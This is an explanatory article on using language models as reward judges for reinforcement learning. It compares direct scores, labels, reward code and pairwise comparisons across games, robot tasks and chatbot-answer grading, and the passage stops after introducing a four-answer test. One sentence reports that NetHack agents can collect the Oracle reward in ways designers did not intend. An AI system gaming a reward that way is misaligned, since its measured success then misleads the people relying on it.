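# Why language models rank outcomes better than they put numbers on them, and when the size of a reward matters

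## What is a reward, and how can a language model supply one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward that grades what happened, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever brought higher rewards. Traditionally, a person writes the rule that produces the reward. This works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as a win, but it works badly for summarising an article, because nobody has a formula for a good summary.

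Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, offer a way around the problem. Their training text contains a great deal about what people want and how things get done, so a researcher can show one a situation or an answer and ask how good it is. The researcher can then use the reply as a reward for training or to choose between answers. A language model used this way is called a judge, as is a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text.

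A judge can give a number or pick the better of two things. These two kinds of reply contain different information, and one may be more reliable than the other.

### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey, a small computer game, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It belongs to MiniGrid, a collection of simple grid worlds that researchers use for testing. The agent, the program that acts, has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on the other side of a wall (*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees*, 2026).

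In the key-and-door game of *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), the agent's observation includes only the 5×5 block of grid squares in front of it, the direction it faces, and whether it has collected the key. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action based on its observation. For example, it might turn left with probability 0.5, step forward with probability 0.3, and so on. Before training, the policy is close to random and the agent wanders about. Training changes these probabilities.

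In the standard game, the agent receives a reward only for reaching the goal, not for picking up the key or opening the door. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives this reward as 1 − 0.9·*t*/*t*<sub>max</sub>, where *t* is the number of steps taken and *t*<sub>max</sub> is the limit at which the episode (one play of the game) ends. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that reaches the goal after 10 steps receives 0.91, and one that reaches it after 50 receives 0.55.

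What training increases is the total over the episode, usually with a discount for delay. If *r*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>1</sub>, *r*<sub>2</sub> and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the discounted sum is

*r*<sub>0</sub> + γ*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ³*r*<sub>3</sub> + …

where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead counts for about 0.35 now, and one that lies twenty steps ahead for about 0.12. Since chance plays a part in most games, the quantity to maximise is the average of this sum over everything that might happen.

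A reward that comes only at the end is easy to define but hard to learn from. An agent that moves at random will rarely fetch the key, open the door and find the goal within one episode, and every episode that falls short earns zero, whether the agent got as far as the door or only bumped into a wall. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) points out that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, a small change to almost any policy leaves the reward unchanged.

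The usual remedy is to reward progress. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes a version of DoorKey that gives 0.2 for the key, 0.4 for the door and 1 for the goal, plus 0.01 for a step towards the current target. Somebody had to choose those numbers, and the next game would need new ones. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same problem. A person knows before playing that keys open doors, whereas an agent has to learn this by interacting with the game. Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues propose taking this common sense from a language model.

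### How a judgement comes out of a language model

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text such as a word, a part of a word or a digit. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model selects one token, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again on the longer text. In symbols, the probability of a whole reply is a product,

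*p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) = *p*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) · *p*(*x*<sub>2</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>) · … · *p*(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*−1</sub>),

with the question itself as a condition throughout.

A language model produces a score by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens, from which the software picks one. Suppose a prompt describes an agent at a locked door with the key in hand and asks for a rating from 0 to 5. The model might give the token "3" a probability of 0.5, "4" a probability of 0.3, and spread the rest over other digits. If the software always takes the most probable token, the score is 3. If it samples according to the probabilities, the same situation may score 3 one time and 4 the next. Many prompts also ask the model to reason first, and the probabilities of the final token then depend on the reasoning it wrote.

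### The forms a judgement can take

The simplest way to get a reward from a language model is to ask it to score a single observation. In *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024) did this for several environments, including NetHack, a large dungeon game that appears often in this literature. The model had to describe the situation and then output a value between 0 and 5, with higher values for more progress towards the goal. The agent received that value as its reward.

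A class label requires less of the judge. Zheng and colleagues had a judge label each of NetHack's short on-screen messages, which describe what has just happened, as helpful or unhelpful for making progress. A helpful message earned a reward of 1 and an unhelpful one earned 0. Their own example shows the drawback of this simple scheme, since finding a few gold pieces earns the agent the same reward as finding hundreds.

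In a comparison, the judge sees two observations and chooses the better one or marks them as equal. In the key-and-door game, the agent might be holding the key in one description and facing a blank wall in the other. *Motif* had the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 choose the first caption, the second or neither. An agent cannot add up verdicts such as "the first", so another step must turn many comparisons into numbers. Chatbot builders face the same choice of format when they score answers. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes reward models that compute a number in their last layer from those that write a token, A or B, for the preferred response.

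The language model can also write code that computes the reward. It writes a function once and doesn't look at individual observations during play. The function reads the game's variables and returns, for instance, 0.2 when the agent first holds the key. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) reviews systems of this kind, including Text2Reward, which turns a description of the goal into Python with a person in the loop, and Eureka, which adds an evolutionary search over candidate functions. According to Zheng and colleagues, these methods require either the environment's source code or a detailed description of its variables, and it is unclear how they would handle images or free text. Consistent with this, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) found that with pixel images as input, reward code from OpenAI's GPT-4o led to 0% success without an expert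 demonstration and 79% with one. The model also still has to choose the numbers, such as 0.2 for the key and 0.4 for the door.

Any judge that has to read observations is slow. In one training run by Zheng and colleagues, the agent took two billion steps in the game, while the judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, labelled some 810,000 captions, or about one for every 2,500 steps. Researchers therefore often train a smaller model, called a fitted reward function, on the judge's labels or comparisons and use it to assign a number to every new observation. The agent may never receive a reward from the judge itself.

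### Order and size

Ordinal information is about which of two things is greater, while information about size also includes how much greater. The lists 0, 0.3, 0.6, 1 and 0, 1, 2, 100 have the same order but very different step sizes. The last step is slightly larger than the others in the first list, but it makes up 98% of the total range in the second.

A comparison gives only the order of outcomes. Class labels give a coarse order, in which all outcomes in the same class are tied. A direct score appears to give both order and size, since a 4 is higher than a 2 and also twice as large. Whether the size means anything has to be tested.

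Testing a judge requires a reference label, which is a value from people, measurement or computation to compare with the judgement. In DoorKey, a program could compute how far the agent still has to go. For written answers, the reference is usually a human rating. Most of the results researchers report use one of four measures to compare judgements with reference labels.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's number and the reference, and it only makes sense if both are on the same scale. Pearson correlation, the common form, runs from −1 to 1 and equals 1 when the judge's numbers rise in a straight line with the reference. Adding a constant to every score or halving every score doesn't change it. The share of pairs ordered correctly is the fraction of all pairs with different reference values in which the judge ranks the higher-valued item first. Guessing gets half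 of them right on average. The tie rate is the share of pairs to which the judge gives equal scores, or which it declares equal. Counting correct pairs requires a convention for ties, and *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) counts each tie as half right, which is what a coin toss would earn on average.

These measures can differ widely. In an invented example, three judges score four moments in the key-and-door game, where true progress is 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.

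| | True progress | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Key in hand | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Door open | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| At the goal | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| Correlation | | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Tied pairs | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Judge A scores the start far too high and squeezes all the progress into the upper half of the scale, yet it puts all six pairs in the right order. Judge B has half of Judge A's error but gets one pair backwards, so an agent that followed its scores would prefer holding the key to having opened the door with it. Judge C has the smallest error but doesn't distinguish between those two moments. A judge can therefore give more accurate scores without ordering outcomes better. Correlation can't replace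 a measure of either accuracy or order, since it is highest for Judge A, whose scores are the least accurate.

### The claim

The first half of the claim is that language models order things better than they measure them. This is widely accepted for human raters. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), explaining how chatbot developers collect people's preferences, calls comparison "often easier and more reliable than absolute scoring". The same may not hold for a model that learned from human text, and the claim about models can mean two things. It can mean that a judge's scores are like Judge A's, in the right order but with the wrong sizes, or that a judge gets more pairs right by comparing two items directly than by scoring each item alone. Either could be true of a model without the other, and the experiments do not all test the same one.

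Training can also depend on the sizes of the scores, so a judge that ranks every outcome correctly may still teach the wrong behaviour. The four moments in the table provide an example. Suppose the agent has opened the door and can either stop there or take a slippery path, which leads to the goal seven times in ten and otherwise returns it to the start. The episode then ends, and the agent receives the judge's score for wherever it is. By true progress, the path is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 on average and stopping is worth 0.6, so the agent should take the path. Judge A ranks the moments correctly, but under its scores the path is worth 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 and stopping is worth 0.8, so training would teach the agent to stay at the door. Training with Judge B would teach the agent to take the path, because its scores make the path worth 0.66 and stopping 0.4, even though it ranks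 one pair the wrong way round.

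## Do agents learn better from a model's comparisons than from its scores?

Researchers can compare the two formats by training one agent on each. In two experiments from 2024, covering video games, web pages, a word puzzle and simulated robots, agents generally learned more from comparisons than from direct scores. In a third experiment, which used class labels instead of scores, comparisons had no advantage. Together, these results suggest that judges have more trouble writing a number than judging an item on its own. However, the experiments differ in more than the form of the judgement, and some of those differences favour comparisons.

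### From preferences to a reward

Klissarov and colleagues introduced the method behind most of this work in *Motif* (2023). They used the game NetHack, which shows a short message on about 10% to 20% of screens. To collect varied messages, they trained an agent for one billion steps to raise the game's score and recorded 100 episodes after every 100 million steps. They repeated this ten times.

Llama 2 then compared pairs of messages. The researchers prompted it to summarise what it knew about NetHack and analyse both messages before choosing. If the reply contained no recognisable choice, they asked once more, and dropped the pair if the second reply had none either. They recorded a tie without querying the model when the two messages were identical.

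Next, they fitted a reward function, which gives each message a number, to the comparisons. They used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two items' numbers into the probability that one item wins. Fitting raises the numbers of the messages that Llama 2 preferred. The researchers then cut off low values and shrank the reward for messages that kept recurring within an episode. A new agent played NetHack with the resulting numbers as its reward, either alone or added to the game's own reward.

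An agent trained only on this fitted reward earned a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. Other tasks rewarded the agent only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, nor did agents with an added bonus for unfamiliar observations, but agents with the fitted reward made significant progress. On the easier task of reaching the second level, the agents with the bonus ended up ahead.

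The hardest task was finding the Oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. Agents that received both the fitted reward and the game's reward succeeded about 30% of the time. Zheng and colleagues point out that agents can collect the Oracle reward in ways the designers did not intend, which is a reason for some caution about this figure.

*Motif* showed that a language model's comparisons can train an agent in a difficult game. Its main experiments compared the method with the game's own reward and with bonuses for novelty, so they don't show whether direct scores from Llama 2 would have worked as well.

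### Four kinds of reward in four environments

A year later, Klissarov and colleagues (2024) tested direct scores alongside comparisons. They also tested reward code written by a language model, and rewards based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model uses to represent a text or an image. An embedding reward measures how similar the current observation's embedding is to that of a written goal.

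The four environments were MiniWob-Hard, Wordle, NetHack and MetaWorld. MiniWob-Hard consists of five small web tasks, such as ticking checkboxes, counting shapes and playing tic-tac-toe. Wordle is the word-guessing game, here with 200 possible words. In MetaWorld, a simulated robot arm opens a drawer, pushes a football into a goal or sweeps a cube into a hole. Llama 3 judged the text environments, and PaliGemma, a small vision-language model, judged the images from MetaWorld. The researchers trained ten agents per condition, each from a different random starting point, and no agent received any reward from the environment itself.

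Comparisons were the only judgements that produced useful rewards in all four environments. Direct scores did nearly as well on MiniWob-Hard, where episodes are short and vary little, but fell much further behind on NetHack. Embeddings gave the weakest results overall.

Reward code could compete with comparisons on MetaWorld, but only when given extra information. With access to the positions of the robot and the objects, GPT-4o's code led to 76% success if the prompt included background knowledge about how the environment works, and 5% if it did not. Code from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 10% and 0% under the same conditions. Comparisons by PaliGemma, a far smaller model than either, led to 72% success from images alone.

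The researchers also trained agents on rewards that people had designed for these environments. Those agents scored 86.3 on average across environments, against 89.93 for agents trained on comparisons. The MetaWorld results in the 89.93 average used a version of PaliGemma with extra training on captioned images. When PaliGemma lacked that training, agents succeeded at the cube-sweeping task only 15% of the time. About 100 captioned images were enough to bring a clear improvement, so the problem had been PaliGemma's failure to understand the pictures rather than the format of the question.

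In Wordle, too, the quality of the fitted reward depended on the judge's knowledge. The researchers wrote a near-optimal Wordle player and estimated how much reward it could still expect from each position. The reward fitted to Llama 3's comparisons correlated almost perfectly with these estimates. When the researchers changed what the coloured tiles mean, the correlation became very poor until they added hints about the new rules to the prompt.

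Choosing between two options is not easy in itself, either. In another test, the researchers showed a model the current observation and an action, and had it pick the true next observation from two candidates. The model did relatively poorly, both on this task and when choosing which of two actions had led from one observation to the next. A model can therefore correctly rank killing a monster above bumping into a wall without being able to identify which key press will kill the monster.

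The MetaWorld result is evidence for yes-or-no judgements at least as much as for comparisons. In the published prompt for comparisons, the researchers ask PaliGemma whether the first image satisfies the task, and then ask the same about the second. They never ask which image is better. For direct scores, they ask how fully an image achieves the task on a scale from 0 to 5.

### Scores and comparisons of images

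*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) is a more closely matched test of direct scores. Its agents learned seven simulated tasks, including three from MetaWorld and three with cloth, rope or water, which are hard to describe in words or code. During training, the software stored images of what the agent had done and drew random pairs of them. The judge first wrote an analysis of how well each image met the goal, then turned that analysis into a choice in response to a second prompt. The researchers fitted a reward function to these choices, leaving out pairs for which the judge reported no difference.

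In the score-based version, the same judge scored each image from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the goal was perfectly achieved, and the researchers fitted a reward function to those scores. Both versions used the same training settings and five runs each. The researchers also trained agents on ideal comparisons, computed from each benchmark's own reward formula, as a rough upper limit on what the method could achieve.

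| Task | Judge | Comparisons against 0-to-1 scores | Comparisons against ideal comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Gemini Pro | Better | Equal |
| Open a drawer | Gemini Pro | Better; the reward fitted to scores stayed at zero | Equal |
| Push a ball into a goal | Gemini Pro | Better | Equal |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | Gemini Pro | Better | Better |
| Fold a cloth diagonally | GPT-4V | Better; closer to a diagonal fold | Worse |
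| Straighten a rope | Gemini Pro | Better; only comparisons led to a fully straight rope | Equal |
| Move a glass of water | Gemini Pro | Better; only comparisons led to delivery without spilling | Equal |

In the cube-sweeping task, the judge's comparisons beat the supposedly ideal ones, probably because of the benchmark's reward formula. The formula includes a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it into a hole. Gemini Pro's only instruction was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole.

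The drawer task shows most clearly how scores can fail. Wang and colleagues think that the judge gave most images a score of 0, and that the fitted function learned to output 0 for everything. Suppose, for example, that 95 of 100 images score 0 and the other five score 0.2. A function that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of only 0.002, so further fitting can barely reduce the error. But an agent that receives 0 whatever it does can't learn which actions are better. Comparing a closed drawer with a slightly open one can still produce a preference.

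The researchers also checked how the fitted rewards changed over a successful demonstration of each MetaWorld task. The reward fitted to comparisons tracked true progress better than the one fitted to scores. It was noisy, with many dips, and for the cube-sweeping task it didn't peak at the end, but agents still learned from it. The comparisons it was fitted to were right more often than wrong on every task, and were generally more accurate when the two images differed more in progress.

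This is the strongest evidence in favour of comparisons, since the researchers fitted a reward function to each kind of judgement and used the same training settings. Comparisons still had one advantage, because the researchers discarded pairs that the judge labelled as no different, whereas a score of 0 could mean either that the drawer was shut or that the judge could not tell. The judges also date from 2023, so these results don't show whether the gap would be as wide with a current model.

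### Labels did as well as comparisons

Zheng and colleagues built three versions of their system, ONI, to compare "helpful" and "unhelpful" labels with pairwise comparisons in NetHack. Llama 3.1 was the judge in all three, and the researchers trained five agents per version. The first version stores the judge's labels in a table and gives no reward for messages not yet labelled. In the second, a reward function learns to predict the labels. The third uses comparisons, much as *Motif* does.

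Agents trained on comparisons did not do significantly better than agents trained on predicted labels. The label-trained agents also matched agents trained with the original *Motif* method on three of four tasks, and did worse only on the Oracle. When the researchers removed the game's own reward, the label-trained agents beat the *Motif* agents on three of four measures of progress. They did so without the recorded games that *Motif* needs, which took an extra billion steps to collect.

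Labels also judge one item at a time, but they did not share the weakness of scores, which suggests that judging items singly is not the problem. Labels required only a rough distinction, and the prompt made it rougher by reserving the positive label for extremely helpful messages and grouping lukewarm, neutral and unhelpful ones together. This supports the part of the claim about telling good from bad.

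But the two versions also differed in other ways. The prompt for labels included four worked examples, such as a message about five gold pieces and its correct label, while the prompt for comparisons had none. The function fitted to comparisons used both the game state and the message, while the one fitted to labels used only the message. The researchers also used a learning rate ten times higher for the function fitted to labels, and weighted the rewards differently.

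These tasks may also be a poor way to tell good rewards from mediocre ones. Zheng and colleagues tested a simpler method that uses no judgement by a language model. It adds up standard numerical representations of the words in a message and measures how close the sum is to that of a written goal. This method matched or nearly matched the others on the same tasks, and failed only when the researchers asked for something more specific, such as killing monsters without collecting gold. Replacing the 8-billion-parameter judge in *Motif* with a 70-billion-parameter one made no significant difference on the two tasks they tried.

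All the tasks take place early in NetHack, where the agent sees only a small fraction of the game's possible messages. The researchers expect comparisons to help more where observations vary more. A reward more fine-grained than a label could matter there, but they did not test this.

### What the fitted reward function contributes

In the 2024 experiment with four environments, the agent received the judge's scores directly, whereas the judge's comparisons were first used to fit a reward function. Fitting can remove errors. Suppose a judge picks the better of two kinds of situation 70% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. A function fitted to 25 such comparisons can follow the majority, which will be right about 98% of the time. Fitting a function to the scores would also reduce random error, by averaging many scores for similar situations. Neither method corrects a mistake that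 the judge makes every time.

ONI lets us see this effect separately, because two of its versions used the same labels from the same judge. Agents that got their rewards from a function fitted to the labels did modestly but consistently better than agents that looked them up in a table. With only 1% of the labels, the agents using the table did much worse, while those using the function did about as well as before, because the function could assign a reward to messages that the judge had never labelled.

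Comparisons show the same effect. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained some agents on comparisons that a vision-language model made directly at every step, and others on the output of a small network fitted to the model's comparisons. The fitted network consistently produced better agents, which Chen and colleagues attribute to it averaging out noise in the model's choices. The fitting may therefore explain some of the gap between comparisons and direct scores in the 2024 experiment.

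Fitting a reward function to scores doesn't always make them work, as the drawer task showed, and fitting one to comparisons can fail too. The comparison version of ONI failed to learn when the researchers stored each distinct message only once. They suspect that common messages, such as the blank one, then appeared in too few pairs for the function to estimate their reward well, even though the agent saw them constantly.

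Training settings are a second source of uncertainty. Klissarov and colleagues (2024) used existing settings for each environment instead of tuning their own. Their NetHack set-up may have favoured comparisons, because it came from *Motif*, which its developers had built around them. NetHack is also where direct scores fell furthest behind. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for all their methods, which rules out favouritism in tuning, but the settings may still suit some kinds of reward better than others. None of these experiments tested scores, labels and comparisons from a single judge with the same fitted network and the same amount of tuning for each.

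### Progress since a moment ago

Newer work mostly starts from comparisons and looks for better ways to use them. Chen and colleagues combine two rewards, both derived from comparisons by Gemini 2.0 Flash. One is the usual function fitted to the comparisons, which gives a number to a single image. They call this reward "absolute", although Gemini never writes a score. The other comes from a network that compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and returns 1 for clear progress, −1 for clear regress and 0 otherwise.

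They illustrate the need for the second reward with a ring-shaped world in which the agent has to keep moving clockwise. Suppose the ring has four positions, A, B, C and D. For every clockwise step to raise the reward, B must score higher than A, C higher than B, D higher than C, and A higher than D. No four numbers can meet all of these conditions. An agent that received a number for each position failed to learn the task, while an agent rewarded for the change since an earlier position succeeded.

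The main tests covered ten tasks, with three training runs each. On the six simpler tasks, which also appear in *RL-VLM-F*, both the combined reward and the *RL-VLM-F* method reached a success rate of 1.00. The methods differed more on the other four tasks, which are set in Minecraft. The table gives the mean success rate and its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the mean is.

| Minecraft task | *RL-VLM-F* method | Combined reward | Detailed reward written by people |
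|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 0.53 ± 0.36 | 0.85 ± 0.05 | 0.99 ± 0.04 |
| Milk a cow | 0.50 ± 0.32 | 0.95 ± 0.00 | 0.38 ± 0.15 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.47 ± 0.38 | 0.70 ± 0.10 | 0.67 ± 0.25 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.29 ± 0.22 | 0.52 ± 0.02 | 0.58 ± 0.33 |

The combined reward has the higher average each time, but the uncertainty around the *RL-VLM-F* figures is so wide that its advantage in shearing sheep, for example, could be chance. The success rates also come from the best moment in each training run, which overstates the performance of methods whose results fluctuate. By this measure, a reward based on image embeddings reached 1.00 on the rope and ball tasks, which Wang and colleagues had found too hard for that kind of reward.

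A reward of 1, 0 or −1 gives the direction of a change but almost nothing about its size, since a small step forward and a large one get the same reward. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this crude signal was most useful in long tasks and in tasks without a clear order of states, while the single-image reward was most useful where progress had an obvious overall measure.

The choice of judge also mattered. Before training, the researchers asked several vision-language models to pick the better image in each of 100 pairs per task. Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on 70% to 91% of pairs, depending on the task. Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters, was right on only 50% to 54%, which is close to guessing, so an agent could hardly learn anything from its comparisons on these tasks.

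### Ranking more than two

A judge can also rank several images at once. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images from three MetaWorld tasks. Luna is a much newer model than the other judges here. A ranking of five images gives ten pairwise comparisons in one reply, but the judge has to tell apart more images that may look very similar.

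To turn rankings into rewards, they used the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best of all the images, then the best of those that remain, and so on. Each image has a fitted number *r*, and its chance of being picked next is its *e*<sup>*r*</sup> divided by the sum of *e*<sup>*r*</sup> over all the images not yet picked. If three images have fitted numbers of 2, 1 and 0, the first is picked first with probability 0.67, and the second is then picked over the third with probability 0.73. The probability of the whole ranking is the product, about 0.49. With only two images, the formula is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

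Rankings were competitive with pairs. One way of using rankings fits the Plackett–Luce model to them, and the other splits each ranking into pairs and fits the Bradley–Terry model to those pairs. In two of the three tasks, one of these two methods had the highest average among methods that learn from preferences. The best Plackett–Luce version reached an average final success rate of 86%, and on the drawer task it equalled agents trained with the ideal reward signal.

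Katkuri and colleagues also report that in every task at least one length of ranking performed about as well as the other methods or better. This result is weaker than it sounds, because ranking gets three attempts per task, one for each length. The best length can differ from task to task, and someone starting on a new task would have to choose it in advance. Ranking has a clear advantage in that it needs fewer requests to the judge. In a preliminary test, it used one request per round of training, compared with four for a simple pairwise method and eight for *RL-VLM-F*.

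### Numbers checked against real behaviour

In most games and robot tasks, a score from 0 to 5 has no correct value outside the scale the researcher chose. Albers, de Groot and colleagues (2025), in *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?*, instead asked for numbers they could check against what people had done. They used four earlier studies of health apps, three about quitting smoking and one about mental well-being, in which the app had to choose what to offer each user.

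In one of these studies, the app decides whether a person preparing to quit smoking should receive feedback from a human. The researchers described an imaginary user to a language model, for example someone who is confident about preparing to quit but doesn't consider it very important, and told the model whether this user received feedback. The model then predicted how much effort the user would put into the next activity, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how the user's attitudes would change. The reward was the predicted effort, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A program used many such predictions to work out which users should receive feedback, and the researchers tested the resulting policy on simulated users modelled on 2,326 real records.

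The study tested five open models, from Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters to Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Their predictions could produce policies that beat the study's baselines, and so could their estimates of rewards and attitude changes on their own. Human raters given the same task did about as well as the models, but neither matched what the program could learn from real records.

The predictions also differed fairly widely across ten paraphrases of each prompt. Longer prompts and step-by-step reasoning helped with some models and studies but not with others. Adding a few real examples was the only change that generally improved either the policies or the estimates.

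Albers and colleagues did not ask for comparisons, so their experiment cannot show whether comparisons would have worked better. It does show that a model's numbers can be good enough to guide a choice between actions, which may only require the right action to get the highest number. The human raters' results also suggest that part of the remaining error comes from the difficulty of predicting a stranger's behaviour from a few facts. A judge comparing two users to predict which will try harder would face the same difficulty.

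## Does the same gap appear when models grade text?

The experiments on agents tested judgements indirectly, through a training run and often a fitted reward function. With text, researchers can check a judgement directly against a reference label for the same answer. The best evidence favours comparisons over direct scores when a judge has to choose between two similar answers. The evidence on larger sets of answers is mixed, and the quality of direct scores varies greatly between judges.

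These tests also show that "bad at numbers" can mean any of the three failures of the invented judges in the key-and-door game. Judge A distorted the scale, Judge B got the order wrong, and Judge C gave tied scores. Subtracting ten points from every score can correct a judge that is too generous, but it can't break a tie or fix a wrong order.

### Choosing the best of four answers

Developers often use best-of-n selection, in which a chatbot writes several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one to use. Landesberg (2026) tested this in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers, all from Meta's Llama models. Two came from the same 70-billion-parameter model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model.

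The judge was the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5. It received one answer at a time and had to consider its helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness. It replied with only a whole number from 0 to 100.

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's selection captures:

recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

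Each term is the average reference label of the answers chosen that way. Suppose the four answers to a prompt have reference labels of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.7425, and the best choice gets 0.90. If a judge gives all four answers the same score, the choice is random and recovery is 0. If it ties the first two for the top score, the choice averages 0.80 and recovery is about 37%.

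Across all answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, but recovery was only 21%. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Landesberg notes that developers often treat a correlation of about 0.5 as a sign that a judge is safe to use.

Ties were a large part of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, and when two answers to the same prompt were compared, they had the same score 67% of the time. In 99% of prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score. Some of these ties may be fair, since two of the answers came from the same model with the same instructions, and the reference labels also tie in 16% of pairs.

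Recovery was lower because GPT-5 gave the answers to a prompt the same few scores, which has to do with how language models write numbers. Having only 20 different scores doesn't explain so many ties. If a judge used 20 values equally often, two scores drawn at random would match only 5% of the time. In a simulation by Landesberg, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels only lowered recovery from 57.6% to 54.9%.

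GPT-5 also got the order wrong. When two scores did differ, the higher one belonged to the better answer 67.6% of the time.

### What an overall correlation hides

The correlation of 0.47 mixes two kinds of agreement. A judge can agree with the reference labels about which prompts generally received good answers, and about which answer to a given prompt is better, but only the second kind of agreement helps to choose an answer.

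An invented example with two prompts makes the difference plain.

| | Reference label | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Prompt 1, answer B | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2, answer A | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Prompt 2, answer B | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The correlation over all four answers is 0.95 because the judge correctly scores the answers to prompt 1 much higher than those to prompt 2. But within each prompt, it gives the worse answer the higher score.

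To remove this effect, Landesberg subtracts each prompt's average score from its scores and its average reference label from its labels, then correlates what remains. This within-prompt correlation is −1 in the example and was 0.27 for GPT-5. Differences between prompts made up 81% of the variance in the reference labels and 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, so differences between answers to the same prompt could have little effect on the overall correlation.

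The choice of test answers can inflate the results further. Landesberg had a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt. Including these answers raised the overall correlation to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, although GPT-5 was no better at telling the other four apart.

Under ideal conditions, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose the quality *O* of each answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the judge's score is

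*S* = ρ*O* + √(1 − ρ²) *Z*

where *Z* is independent noise with the same distribution as *O*. The correlation between *S* and *O* is then ρ, and an answer with score *S* has an expected quality of ρ*S*. The answer with the top score therefore has an expected quality of ρ times the expected top score. Since scores and qualities follow the same distribution, the expected top score equals the expected quality of the best answer. A random choice is worth 0 on average, so recovery is ρ.

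This formula predicts a recovery of 27% for GPT-5, but Landesberg measured 21%. Landesberg attributes the six-point difference to ties and other ways real scores depart from the ideal. But ties also reduce the within-prompt correlation, so their full effect is larger than that difference suggests.

### The same pairs, scored and compared

To find out how much information the ties had hidden, Landesberg had the same version of GPT-5 compare the two answers in each of 7,000 pairs. The model replied A, B or tie and rated its confidence.

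| | Direct scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Tied pairs | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right order, among pairs not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right order, counting a tie as half right | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Most of the improvement came from pairs that had tied. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 had given equal scores although the reference labels differed. When it compared these answers, it chose a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy, so it could often tell which answer was better even though it had scored them equally. A coin toss would have been right half the time, so by a rough calculation these pairs account for about 17 of the 20 points gained in the third row of the table.

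The comparison prompt told GPT-5 to choose a winner unless the answers were truly indistinguishable, while the scoring prompt didn't ask it to make fine distinctions. That difference probably explains some of the drop in ties, but not why the forced choices were right so often.

A lack of reasoning doesn't seem to explain the weak scores either. In a separate test on 300 prompts, asking the judge to think step by step before scoring lowered its accuracy from 39% to 35%.

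The 61.2% figure is too high as an estimate for similar answers, because 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and accuracy on those pairs was nearly perfect. These pairs raise the results for both formats, so they cast more doubt on the level of recovery than on the advantage of comparisons. All the results also depend on the reference labels. Landesberg took these from an earlier dataset without reconstructing them from votes, and describes them as stand-ins for true quality.

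### From two answers to four

Choosing among four answers by comparison takes more work because it requires judging six pairs and combining the verdicts. Landesberg first tried this with the comparisons already available for 3,741 of the prompts, ranking answers by their results against the others. Recovery rose from 20.7% with scores to 51.3% with comparisons, and the rate at which the judge picked the best answer rose from 31.8% to 40.8%. But only 0.02% of prompts had all six comparisons, and Landesberg calls the result exploratory.

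Two smaller tests used all six comparisons, and in both of them direct scores did better.

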